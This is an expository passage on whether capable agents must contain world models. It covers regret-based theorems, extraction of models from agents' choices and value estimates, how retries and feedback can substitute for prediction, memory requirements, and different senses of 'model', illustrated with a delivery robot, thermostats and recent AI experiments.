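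If an agent is allowed a regret δ, defined here as an absolute shortfall in expected utility, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak causal links. The error in the model's probabilities is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, a causal model with a small error is enough to find decisions whose regret is proportional to that error. In this setting, an approximate model is both necessary and sufficient for approximately optimal behaviour.

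The proof again involves searching for the point where the agent's choice switches. Interventions can be mixed in any proportion, so a perfect agent's switching point can be found exactly. But in the lift example k must be a whole number, so a perfect agent yields only an approximate model.

The 2024 theorem does not cover the delivery robot, because it excludes agents whose decisions change the parts of the environment that their success depends on. The 2025 theorem covers such agents but implies less about causes. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change in the same time step, one causing the other. An agent needs only the transition probabilities to plan perfectly for every goal, and these probabilities almost always fit either causal direction. An agent therefore needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals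 in a fixed one.

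## Agents judged on average and from finite data

The theorems of the previous section assume that the agent's failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to a given depth. No practical test can establish this bound, because a tester can only sample the goals. If the agent always fails at even one untested goal, δ is 1 and the theorems imply nothing.

Trying every goal is infeasible because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a sub-goal can be any set of the 100 state-action pairs, which gives about 10³⁰ possible sets before any are combined into sequences. Even the bets used in the proofs number 102,000 if each has 50 tries (2,000 transitions with 51 values of k each).

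Suppose a tester picks 1,000 of these bets at random and the agent gets all of them right. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that the agent errs on at most 0.3 per cent of the bets. That still allows about 300 errors, so δ could be 1. The *average regret*, the mean of the agent's regret over all the bets, can be at most 0.003.

### Right on average but not every time

The difference matters for current AI models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a family counted as correct only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each.

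The drop would have been larger if errors were independent, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would then make no errors in 16 tries only about 60 per cent of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six of its recorded runs. The measured failure rate on such a question is 1, so even on elementary questions, a model can be right 97 per cent of the time and still violate every useful worst-case bound.

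Answering correctly sixteen times in a row is a far weaker requirement than succeeding at every goal, but it is already harder to measure than success on a single try. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.5 percentage points on single tries and 4.3 points on consistency.

An average also depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel got wrong, so their 97 per cent does not estimate accuracy on everyday questions.

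### From average regret to a model

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem that needs only a bound on average regret. The delivery robot again bets on either "at most k successes" or "more than k" in N tries with success probability P, and it may choose between the two bets at random.

The first step is a lemma that ties regret to wrong choices. Suppose the better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with ½ − m, where m is the *margin*. If the robot picks the worse bet with probability w and then carries out its tries perfectly, its regret is

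δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

For example, suppose the better bet wins 75 per cent of the time, so m = 0.25. A robot that chooses wrongly one time in ten wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 per cent of the time. Its regret is 0.05/0.75, or 0.067, which equals its error rate of 0.1 times 0.67.

A small regret therefore forces w to be small unless the two bets are nearly even. For every bet with a margin of at least γ,

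w ≤ δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

The next step is to estimate P from the robot's choices. The worst-case proof used the smallest k at which the agent chooses "at most k", so one wrong choice at k = 1 would ruin the estimate. Nayebi instead sums the probability that the agent chooses "more than k" over all k from 0 to N. For a perfect agent, this sum is the median number of successes, which is close to NP. Subtracting a half and dividing by N gives the estimate P̂, and each wrong choice shifts it by at most 1/N.

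The bets with margins below γ may all be wrong, since regret hardly constrains them. They lie close to the mean, however, and Chebyshev's inequality limits their number to 2t√(NP(1 − P)) + 2, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). On the other bets, the lemma limits the total probability of wrong choices to the sum of the regrets divided by c. Adding the two parts, dividing by N and averaging over all transitions yields

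average |P̂ − P| ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c + O(1/N)

where δ̄ is the average regret over all transitions and all values of k.

The proof works for any margin γ between 0 and ½. At γ = 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. The table shows the bound for an average regret of 0.05, with the constants from the proof in the terms of order 1/N.

| Tries N | t/√N | δ̄/c | Terms of order 1/N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.075 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
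| 5,000 | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 500,000 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.000 | 0.077 |

Greater depth does not remove the 0.075. In the worst-case theorem, by contrast, the whole bound shrinks to zero as depth increases.

### Why depth no longer makes up for regret

Part of this 0.075 comes from the choice of γ. As γ approaches ½, c approaches 1 and the leftover term approaches δ̄, which is 0.05 here, but t grows without limit. A larger γ therefore helps only when there are very many tries. At γ = 0.45 and N = 500,000, the total is 0.059 instead of 0.077.

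A better proof could not bring the remaining 0.05 down to zero. Suppose P = 0.5 and N = 5,000, and the robot switches to "at most k" at k = 2,250 instead of 2,500. It chooses wrongly at 250 of the 5,001 values of k and almost always loses those bets, except the ones closest to 2,500. Its average regret is about 0.046. It makes exactly the same choices as a perfect robot in a building where P is 0.45. Nobody who saw only the choices could tell the two robots apart, so any method of estimating P from them must be wrong by at least 0.025 in one of the buildings. The same holds with more tries if the robot's switching point stays 5 per cent of N too low. The worst-case theorem excludes this robot because the robot fails almost completely at some of the bets, which puts its δ close to 1.

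The theorem also bounds only the average error over all transitions. The estimate for an important transition, such as whether a brake engages, may be completely wrong while the average error is small. Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time, using bets whose best achievable success rate depends only on the transition being certified. They need a transition's true probability, or a reliable estimate of it, to decide whether to certify it.

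Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the lift doors open half the time, whether the robot presses the button or waits. A hidden coin toss might decide the outcome regardless of the button, or pressing might reverse what the coin decided. The probabilities are the same in both cases. But if the robot waited and the doors opened, pressing would also have opened them in the first case and kept them shut in the second. Nayebi concludes that low regret implies a model of what actions will do, but not, in general, of what a different action would have done.

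### What a thousand tests can establish

In the theorem, δ̄ is the true average over all the bets, while a tester has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference for independent values between 0 and 1. With M sampled goals, the true mean exceeds the measured one by more than

√(ln(1/α)/(2M))

with probability at most α. For 1,000 goals and α = 0.05, this is about 0.04. Dividing by c = 0.67 adds about 0.06 to the bound on the model's error. If the measured average regret is 0.05, the part of the bound that depth cannot remove rises from 0.075 to about 0.13. Bringing the uncertainty in the regret down to 0.01 would take about 15,000 goals.

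Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about how the regrets vary, so its bound is often looser than necessary. For an agent with no regret on any of the 1,000 goals, it gives an upper bound of 0.04 on the average regret, while the calculation above gives 0.003.

These figures assume that the tester can measure the regret on each goal exactly, but one run of a goal yields only a success or a failure. The tester can divide this result by the best possible success rate, which is at least ½ because one of the two bets always wins at least half the time. This gives a number between 0 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, so the uncertainty doubles to about 0.08, which adds 0.12 to the bound. The tester can avoid this extra noise by reading the agent's choice probabilities directly.

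Regret is also difficult to calculate, because the best possible success rate depends on P, the quantity that the agent is supposed to know. A tester who can calculate regret exactly already has a model of the environment. However, no agent can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so regret never exceeds the agent's failure rate on the goal, which a tester can use as an upper limit without knowing P. This limit is loose for shallow goals but tightens as they get deeper. At P = 0.5, even a perfect robot loses 5.5 per cent of its bets on average with 50 tries, but only 0.6 per cent with 5,000.

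The goals must also be drawn independently and at random from the bets over which the theorem averages. An ordinary benchmark contains tasks that people find useful or interesting, and few of them require an agent to bet on how often an action will have a certain outcome. A low failure rate on such a benchmark therefore does not satisfy the theorem's premise, however many tasks the benchmark contains.

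### How small an average regret has to be

An agent can achieve a small average regret, such as 0.05, without knowing anything about its environment. In the theorem, bets are drawn uniformly from all combinations of state, action, next state and k. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Most of the bets therefore concern events that are rare or impossible.

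A robot that always bets on "at most k" is wrong only when k is below the median number of successes, which is the case for a fraction of about P of the values of k. Its average regret over all transitions is therefore at most about 0.05. The estimate extracted from its choices is P̂ = 0 for every transition, and the average error of this estimate is also 0.05. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows an error of at least 0.075, but an estimate of 0 for every transition is not a world model.

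The problem gets worse in larger environments. With a million states, the same robot has an average regret of about one in a million. An average regret shows that an agent knows its environment only if it is well below the regret of an agent that ignores the environment, which here is one divided by the number of states. That baseline shrinks as the environment grows, but a test with 1,000 goals looks equally conclusive at any size, because neither the bound, as Nayebi points out, nor Hoeffding's inequality depends on the number of possible goals.

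A tester can largely avoid this by choosing other bets. If each action has five equally likely outcomes and the tester asks only about those, an agent that always bets on "at most k" has an average regret of nearly 0.2. The proof bounds the error for each transition separately before averaging, so it also holds for this selection of bets. For partly observed environments, Nayebi assumes that each of the two answers is clearly right in some minimum share of the tests, to exclude agents that always give the same answer.

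### What an agent has to remember

When an agent cannot see the true state of its environment, its current view can be the same after different histories. For example, the robot may see the same thing at the lift whether or not it passed an "out of order" sign on the way. Nayebi derives what such an agent must remember. A *test* is a fixed sequence of actions and a result the agent might observe, such as pressing the button and seeing the doors open. The agent bets for or against that result. These bets concern only what the agent can observe, unlike the goals about hidden states in Cifuentes's theorem.

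Suppose the doors open with a probability of at least 0.75 if the robot saw no sign and at most 0.25 if it did. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet on the doors opening with the same probability in both. Whatever this probability is, the robot's chances of betting wrongly in the two cases add up to 1. By the lemma, its regrets then add up to at least c = 0.67, so they average at least 0.33. For a whole distribution of tests and pairs of histories that end in the same view, the result is

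δ̄ ≥ qc/2

Here q is the share of cases in which the agent has the same memory after both histories, even though the test separates them by the margin γ in opposite directions.

An average regret of 0.05 thus implies that q is at most 0.15, and q tends to zero if the regret does. The agent must distinguish most of the clearly different histories, but it may confuse some. The theorem does not restrict how the agent treats histories that no test separates clearly.

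The robot can remember the sign without knowing how likely the doors are to open. Suppose an indicator light will be either on all day or off all day, and the robot cannot yet see which. The best bet on every test is the same whether the chance of "on" is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi uses an example like this to prove that an agent can bet perfectly without revealing the probabilities.

To recover these probabilities, the tester can offer a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, much like the coin comparison in the previous section. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is now the average regret on these choices. For K = 10 and δ̄ = 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which allows a typical error of up to 0.15. Even a small regret permits a considerable error because choosing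 wrongly between two nearly equal chances adds very little regret.

### Reading models from choices

Richens and colleagues tested whether one can extract a model from agents that violate the worst-case assumption. Their environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained the agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, retraining ten times for each length. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices between goals such as "three successes in a row" and "five failures in a row".

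Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the worst-case theorem gave no useful bound. For example, an agent that has never seen an outcome with a probability of 0.05 may believe it is impossible. Offered a choice between one success and 600 failures in a row, it would then pick the failures, even though their chance is about 4 in 100 trillion, compared with 1 in 20 for the success.

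The extracted models were nevertheless fairly accurate. Their mean error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. This comparison is between agents with different amounts of training, however. For any one agent, deeper goals soon stopped helping:

| Maximum goal depth | Mean error, 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
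|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

(The averages seem to cover mainly the possible transitions. Over all 20 next states, even two completely different sets of probabilities differ by at most 0.1 on average.)

The error settles at about the level one would expect from the training data. A random walk of 10,000 steps visits each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 observations is off by 0.03 on average. Deeper goals reveal the agent's own model more precisely, but they cannot correct the mistakes in it. This agrees with the theorem for average regret, in which an error remains at any depth.

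The agents in this experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the extraction procedure can find this model from the agents' choices alone, even when an agent fails completely at some goals. It does not test whether an agent could have become equally competent without a model.

Lu and colleagues used an environment of the same size and then a maze with 625 states, where they certified only some of the transitions. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it often got stuck in loops. This suggests that an agent's knowledge can be good in some places and poor in others, and that an average would conceal this. However, certification compares the agent's choices with the true probabilities, so it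 selects the transitions that the agent knows well, which partly explains the low error among them.

### Reading models from value estimates

Many agents learn no explicit model. They learn *action values* instead: Q(s, a, g) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s while it pursues goal g. Accurate action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a, g) = average of [r(s′, g) + βV(s′, g)]

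where s′ is the next state, r the immediate reward, V the value of being in the next state and β a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. The average is over the possible next states, so the equation depends on the transition probabilities.

Training normally adjusts an agent's action values until they fit the environment. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, instead keep a trained agent's values fixed and search for the transitions that fit them best. Values for a single goal may not be enough to determine the transitions. In a maze, an action's value may show only that it leads to a place five steps from the goal, and there may be several such places. Values for several goals narrow the possibilities, much as distances to several landmarks determine a position on a map.

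Letcher and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost every choice of rewards if actions have deterministic outcomes, and as many goals as states are enough if outcomes are random. They also allow for errors in the values. With random outcomes, the error in the extracted probabilities is at most proportional to the error in the values. With deterministic outcomes, the extracted model is exactly right as long as the errors in the values are small compared with the differences between states.

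In the main experiment, agents learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four positions. Their action values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. This may be because the extraction depends on how the values of neighbouring states relate to each other, and those relations may be nearly right even if the values are not. Tolerating error in an agent's value estimates therefore need not produce a similar error in its model.

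The low error in predicting the next state would be weak evidence by itself, since an arm moves little in one time step and a model that predicted no movement might also score well. Stronger evidence is that new controllers trained entirely inside the extracted model performed almost optimally in the real simulation, even when the goal was to reach a certain speed of rotation. The original agents had only had goals about position.

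Agents that performed better also contained more accurate models. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's performance and the error of its extracted model was −0.98. A larger network could improve both, so the correlation does not show that better models caused better performance.

In a second environment, a car had to build up momentum to climb a hill. One agent was trained on goals about position and another on goals about speed. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can learn nearly the same model. But the two models share most of their errors, and some of these may come from the extraction method or the type of network rather than from what the agents learned.

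These agents had no explicit model, so the study is better evidence that training on goals can produce a model than the experiment of Richens and colleagues is. But its procedure needs more access than theirs, because it uses the agent's internal value estimates and the reward for each goal. Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not cover partly observed environments or agents that do not learn action values, and that they have not tested the method in very large environments with finitely many states.

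### From twenty states to larger environments

Small environments are useful because the experimenter knows every transition probability and can calculate both the agent's regret and the error of the extracted model. They can refute general claims, such as the claim that complete failure at some goals makes extraction impossible. They are less informative about whether the methods would work on an AI agent that browses the web or writes software, because nobody can list the states of those environments or knows the true transition probabilities, and the agent has seen most situations at most once.

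Size alone makes extraction difficult. The maze with 625 states has nearly two million combinations of state, action and next state, and the extraction procedure of Richens and colleagues needs several choices from the agent for each. An experimenter who knows that the agent can only move to neighbouring squares can skip almost all of these combinations, but this is part of the knowledge of the environment that the procedure was supposed to extract.

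## When feedback can replace a model in an AI system

Nobody can yet extract a world model from an agent that works in a large environment, so performance remains the main evidence that it has one. In a thermostat, good performance is weak evidence of a model, because high gain can produce the same small error. AI agents can similarly use feedback in place of a model by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again.

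### The world as its own model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* that a robot needs no internal description of its surroundings because it can keep observing them. Richens and colleagues summarize his view as the claim that the world is its own best model. The thermostat with u = −kx works this way, reacting to the temperature and storing nothing.

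Richens and colleagues grant that agents without an explicit model have learned a wide range of tasks, but they cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models. They conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to agents that can pursue many long-term goals.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The delivery robot has to choose its bet with its first action, and the procedure that extracts the model uses only that action. Even if the first ten button presses clearly show that the robot chose badly, it cannot change its bet.

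The rest of the goal suits Brooks's kind of robot. To get back to the lift after each press, the robot in the proof repeatedly takes a step that has some chance of bringing it closer. If a step goes wrong, it continues from wherever it is, and it is certain to arrive eventually. It has to know which steps can bring it closer, but not how likely they are to do so.

The result depends heavily on making the robot bet early. Suppose instead that it can bet whenever it likes, and that presses before the bet do not count. A robot that knows nothing about the probability P can then press the button 1,000 times, count how often the doors open, and bet accordingly. If P = 0.5 and the bet concerns the next 50 tries, its chance of winning is at most about 5 per cent below the best possible, whatever threshold k the tester picks. The robot always starts by practising, so its first action reveals nothing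 about P. By the time it bets, it has an estimate of P, typically off by 0.016, but it acquired that estimate during the task.

In discussing how world models might have evolved, Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal might have to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, because a failure could kill it, and that it would then need a model.

### Retries in place of prediction

Suppose a coding agent writes a correct program 30 per cent of the time, and reliable tests show whether each program works. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

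1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

The agent is no better than before at predicting which program will work, so its first attempt at the next task again has a 30 per cent chance of success.

Reaching 99 per cent takes 13 attempts and reaching 99.9 per cent takes 20. Reducing the failure rate tenfold therefore takes about seven more attempts, whereas in the room a tenfold smaller error required ten times the gain. Better prediction still reduces the number of attempts needed. If each attempt succeeded 60 per cent of the time, six would be enough for 99 per cent.

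Retries can also help an agent complete long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the chance of completing every step on the first attempt is about 1 in 29 billion. With up to ten attempts at each step, the chance of completing the task is 56 per cent, and with up to twenty it is 98 per cent. Success on a long task therefore does not show that an agent can predict the effects of its actions.

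The comparison with high gain is only an analogy. Retrying does not amplify an error signal, and no theorem transfers results from one setting to the other. A high-gain controller also keeps the error small throughout, while a retrying agent may fail many times before it succeeds. But retries, like high gain, can replace knowledge only under certain conditions, and the two sets of conditions are similar. The table shows how the 97 per cent changes when one of the conditions for retries fails.

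| Condition | How it fails in the example | Success rate | Comparable limit on high gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate feedback | The tests pass one wrong program in five | 68% | Sensor bias |
| Quick feedback | The deadline leaves time for only three attempts | 66% | Delay |
| Cheap retries | The budget covers only five attempts | 83% | Amplified noise, which makes extra gain costly |
| Independent attempts | The agent can never solve half the tasks, and solves the rest 60% of the time per attempt | 50% | Saturation, where extra gain no longer changes the input |
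| Reversible actions | One failed attempt in ten ends the task | 80% | An unstable plant, such as the balanced broom, that has tipped too far |

More attempts would not help much in the first row, because the agent stops at the first program that passes, and 32 per cent of passing programs are wrong.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) gives an extreme example of irreversible actions. An agent trapped in a room can try to break down a reinforced door or crawl into an air vent, and it can't undo either choice. It has to predict which will work, or test both in a simulation.

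### Experiments with retries

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, tested whether real agents benefit from feedback or just from having more attempts. The model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, with 90 runs in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Correct answers | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
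|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| With a description of the dataset | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Description, up to two retries with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Description, up to two retries without any message | 76.7% | 20.7% |

In the last condition, the experimenter sent the original request again, without the error message, whenever a program failed to run or its output had the wrong form. This worked about as well as showing the model its errors. Retried runs ended in a correct answer 67 per cent of the time without error messages and 70 per cent with them. But the experiment is small, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −12 to 13 percentage points.

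The retries also contributed less than it appears from the table. They produced 14 of the 69 correct answers in the condition with error messages and 10 of the 69 in the condition without them. The other 55 and 59 answers were correct on the first attempt, compared with 46 in the condition without retries. All three conditions began with the same prompt, so roughly half of the apparent gain was probably luck.

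The description of the dataset corrected a different kind of mistake. Without it, 39 of the 90 runs selected the wrong data, such as the wrong population group, and with it only four did. A program that selects the wrong data usually runs normally, so it would not have triggered a retry. Knowledge of the environment therefore removed errors that the feedback could not detect. Even with retries, about one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

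More informative feedback can do much better than a repeated request. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to five attempts at each task and varied what the models were told after a failure. On a benchmark of reasoning with specialised knowledge, they measured the share of requirements missed at the first attempt that a later attempt fixed. This share was 36.5 per cent for independent attempts, 34.4 per cent when the models were told only that they had failed, and 36.8 per cent when they received a critique from a language model that had not seen the grading criteria. It rose to 73.8 per cent when the critic had seen the criteria. The knowledge behind this improvement came from the critic, so the final score is weak evidence of what the model knew beforehand.

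Learning only that an attempt failed is more useful to a model that can work out why. On two coding benchmarks, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 17 to 26 points higher when it learned that its earlier programs had failed than when it made independent attempts. Yen and colleagues attribute this to its ability to reason about why the code failed. Using sparse feedback well may therefore require some of the knowledge that feedback was supposed to replace. It also seems to be a different skill from succeeding through repeated independent attempts, since the gains from the two were uncorrelated (−0.08) across 26 combinations of model and benchmark.

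Feedback can also make attempts less independent. In the same coding tests, 48 per cent of the revisions by the model Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the program that had just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in all six small language models it tests. After a failed call to a software tool and its error message appeared in the transcript, the models became more likely to write exactly the same call. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they wrote that call on 19 per cent of items, compared with 0 per cent before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, whatever the error message said. Sending the original request again, as Necula did, avoids this because the model never sees its failed program.

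### Acting with and without foresight

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) compared agents that act immediately with agents that first consider the outcome of each action. In a text-based simulation, the agents performed household tasks such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away. In most conditions, the agent proposed several actions, scored them and took the highest-scoring one. The experimenters varied the note that accompanied each proposal. The table shows the share of 134 tasks that each of two models completed within 40 steps.

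| What the agent has before it acts | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it reacts at once | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Scores for several actions, no notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Notes on what it last saw at each place | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Its own predictions of what it would see next | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| What it would really see next | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Predictions helped Qwen as much as the truth did, even though it does not have an accurate model of the household. When Qwen went somewhere because it had predicted that the object would be there, the object was there only 32 per cent of the time. Notes that only recalled earlier observations gave two thirds of the gain over scoring alone that predictions gave. Chen and Chen conclude that writing a prediction before a choice mainly draws the agent's attention to information it already has.

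For Gemma, no condition did better than reacting at once, not even true foresight of the next step. In this environment, a poor but possible action adds about 1.5 steps on average, and an impossible one wastes a single step. An agent with 40 steps can recover from many of these mistakes, so a model has less to add. On single decisions, where an agent has no chance to recover, the true next observation raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points in the three models tested, while their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points.

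This study compares ways of using knowledge, since a language model that reacts at once may still rely on an implicit model. It is also hard to interpret results in which foresight doesn't help. Qian and colleagues let nine models that process images and text try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most did slightly worse on average with this option, and some used it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The models mainly had trouble deciding when to simulate and what to conclude from the result, so the experiment does not show that prediction was unnecessary for the tasks. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may use a simulator better.

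### From a stored model to memory

The robot that practised before betting needed no model at the start, but it had to remember its count. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind. Their agent works in one of several environments and has to find out which one from its own actions and observations.

Suppose the robot works in two buildings that look the same, but in one of them the lift's up and down buttons are swapped. At the lift, the right action in one building is wrong in the other. Let g be the cost of choosing wrongly there, ρ the minimum probability that any near-optimal policy reaches the lift, and γᵗ the factor by which a reward loses value if it comes t steps later. If the robot's expected reward is within ε of the best possible in both buildings, then its memories at the lift must differ between the buildings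 by at least

1 − 2ε/(ργᵗg)

The general formula allows a different arrival time in each building. The difference in memory is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the robot's memory has the same distribution in both buildings and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. As with the "out of order" sign in Nayebi's theorem, the reason is that a robot with the same memory in both buildings would make the same choices in both.

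With ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.9 and g = 0.5, a shortfall of 0.045 implies a distance of at least 0.8. Someone who saw only the robot's memory could then guess the building correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. The requirement weakens as the allowed shortfall grows, and disappears at 0.225.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world, ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with a goal at the end of one arm. In half of the cases, the controls for up and down are swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, predictions from its internal state of whether the controls were swapped were 48 per cent accurate, no better than chance. After the agent had entered an arm and come back, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent for agents with memory but stayed at 50 per cent for the one without. Agents with memory reached the goal 75 to 88 per cent of the time, and the memoryless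 agent 19 per cent. The 19 per cent figure exaggerates the disadvantage of having no memory, because an agent that committed to one arm would succeed half the time.

On the first visit, even a very good agent cannot yet remember anything useful. This is consistent with the theorem because the agent can undo a wrong step at the fork. Doing so takes two extra moves and loses at most about 0.04 in a task worth 1, so g is small. An agent that guesses at random loses half of g on average, which is exactly the shortfall at which the theorem stops requiring any difference in memory. If the wrong step led into a trap, g would be close to 1 and no agent could do well without knowing the controls in advance.

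ForkWorld resembles the problem of the heat pump with unknown control direction, whose controller also found the sign by trial and stored the result.

Feedback therefore moves part of the requirement from a model stored beforehand to memory acquired during the task, but the agent must still know in advance how to act in each environment once it has identified which one it is in. The memory may also hold much less than a model, such as a single bit for the swapped controls. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can recover the local transition probabilities from the memory if it also suffices to predict, within a small error, how well each action would do on a range of test goals. Success at the agent's ordinary goals does not guarantee this extra assumption.

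### When success is evidence of a model

The strength of a success rate as evidence of a model therefore depends on when the agent receives feedback and what it can still change afterwards. Passing a set of software tests after ten attempts is weak evidence, because an agent can get the same result by guessing and checking. The same score at the first attempt, without running any code, is much stronger evidence that the agent can predict what its program will do. A tester can measure the difference by withholding feedback, just as freezing a thermostat's sensor shows whether the controller has stored the signal. In the earlier example, withholding feedback would reduce the success rate from 97 to 30 per cent.

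Success without feedback still doesn't prove that an agent has an internal model. If the robot always faces the same bet in the same building, it can learn the right answer by rote. Goals that concern only the next step require at most a ranking of actions, as the theorem on immediate outcomes showed. The evidence for a model is strongest when an agent succeeds at many unfamiliar goals that force it to commit early to a choice with distant consequences.

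Most practical work mixes steps that an agent can retry with steps that it has to get right the first time. An agent that moves a company's records to a new database can test its conversion program repeatedly on a copy, and success there mainly shows that it can use the test results. But if it also has to decide whether any other program still needs the old records before deleting them, and no test covers this, it has to predict the consequences. A high success rate over the whole job may come almost entirely from the steps that the agent could repeat, so a tester interested in the agent's model should score the irreversible decisions separately.

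## What counts as a model once error is allowed

Success at decisions that an agent cannot take back is good evidence of a model, but the theorems in this field do not all mean the same thing by "model". The word has at least four senses:

- A *generator* is a part that can produce the needed signal by itself, like the thermostat's integrator.
- A *correspondence* is a match between the states of a controller and the states of the world that persists as both change.
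- *Recoverable information* is what an outsider can work out about the world by querying a system, as with the delivery robot's bets.
- A *mechanism* is a part that the system itself uses to predict the results of possible actions and choose between them.

Craik's working model of reality in the mind is a mechanism, and so is the kind of model AI safety researchers hope to find and inspect. No theorem covered so far implies that a regulator must contain such a mechanism.

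| Sense | Where the proof comes from | Effect of a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Francis and Wonham (linear), Sontag (nonlinear) | Approximate if gain is limited, otherwise possibly absent |
| Correspondence | Wonham's abstract version | Fails unless small errors count as zero |
| Recoverable information | The theorems on AI agents | Becomes less accurate |
| Mechanism | None | – |

The integrator is a generator because its stored value corresponds to the strength of the draught, and an engineer can calculate the draught from that value. But the integrator is not a mechanism, because the thermostat never compares what would happen if it heated more or less.

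An AI agent can contain recoverable information about the world without having a mechanism that uses it to make predictions, and the two are easy to confuse. Richens and colleagues claim that learning a sufficiently capable policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. Suppose an engineer calculates the best answer to each of the delivery robot's bets and copies the answers into its memory. Anyone who queries the robot can then recover the lift's probabilities, although only the engineer made any predictions.

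### A rock that matches the waves

Imran Thobani's objection to the abstract theorem is that the correspondence it proves is too easy to find. His example is a radioactive rock by the sea. The rock's radioactivity declines predictably, so it shows how many hours of the day have passed, and in particular whether that number is even or odd. One wave arrives every hour, and high waves alternate with low ones. If the first wave, at hour zero, is high, it flings the rock up the beach, out of reach of all later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed for good. From then on, the state of the rock determines the state of the waves:

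| Position of the rock | Hours passed | Present wave |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | Even | High |
| Beach | Odd | Low |
| Seabed | Even | Low |
| Seabed | Odd | High |

The rock meets the theorem's two main conditions. Nothing outside affects it after the first wave, so its next state depends only on its present one, and one can tell from its state what the waves are doing. The theorem also needs a set of target states, but one can choose the four combinations in the table, which the rock and the waves never leave. On any given day the rock's position is fixed, so its two remaining states match the two kinds of wave one to one, which makes the rock a model of the waves in the theorem's sense although it controls nothing.

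Thobani argues that similar examples exist almost wherever the supposed controller contains some kind of clock, because many regular processes match the passage of time. The objection does not affect the other senses of "model" in the same way, because a generator has to cancel a disturbance, which the rock does not do, and the theorems on AI agents require success at many goals.

A tolerance makes such cases easier to find. Real waves alternate imperfectly, so an exact match would not last. If a few mismatches are acceptable, the rock counts as a model again, and so do some objects that match only by luck. Suppose an object is in one of two states at random each hour, like a coin toss. If either state can be paired with high waves, the chance that the object matches the waves for ten hours is 0.2 per cent. Allowing two mismatches raises this to 11 per cent. A longer record largely rules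 out luck, since the chance of at most 20 mismatches in 100 hours is about one in a billion, but it does not rule out clocks, because they keep matching.

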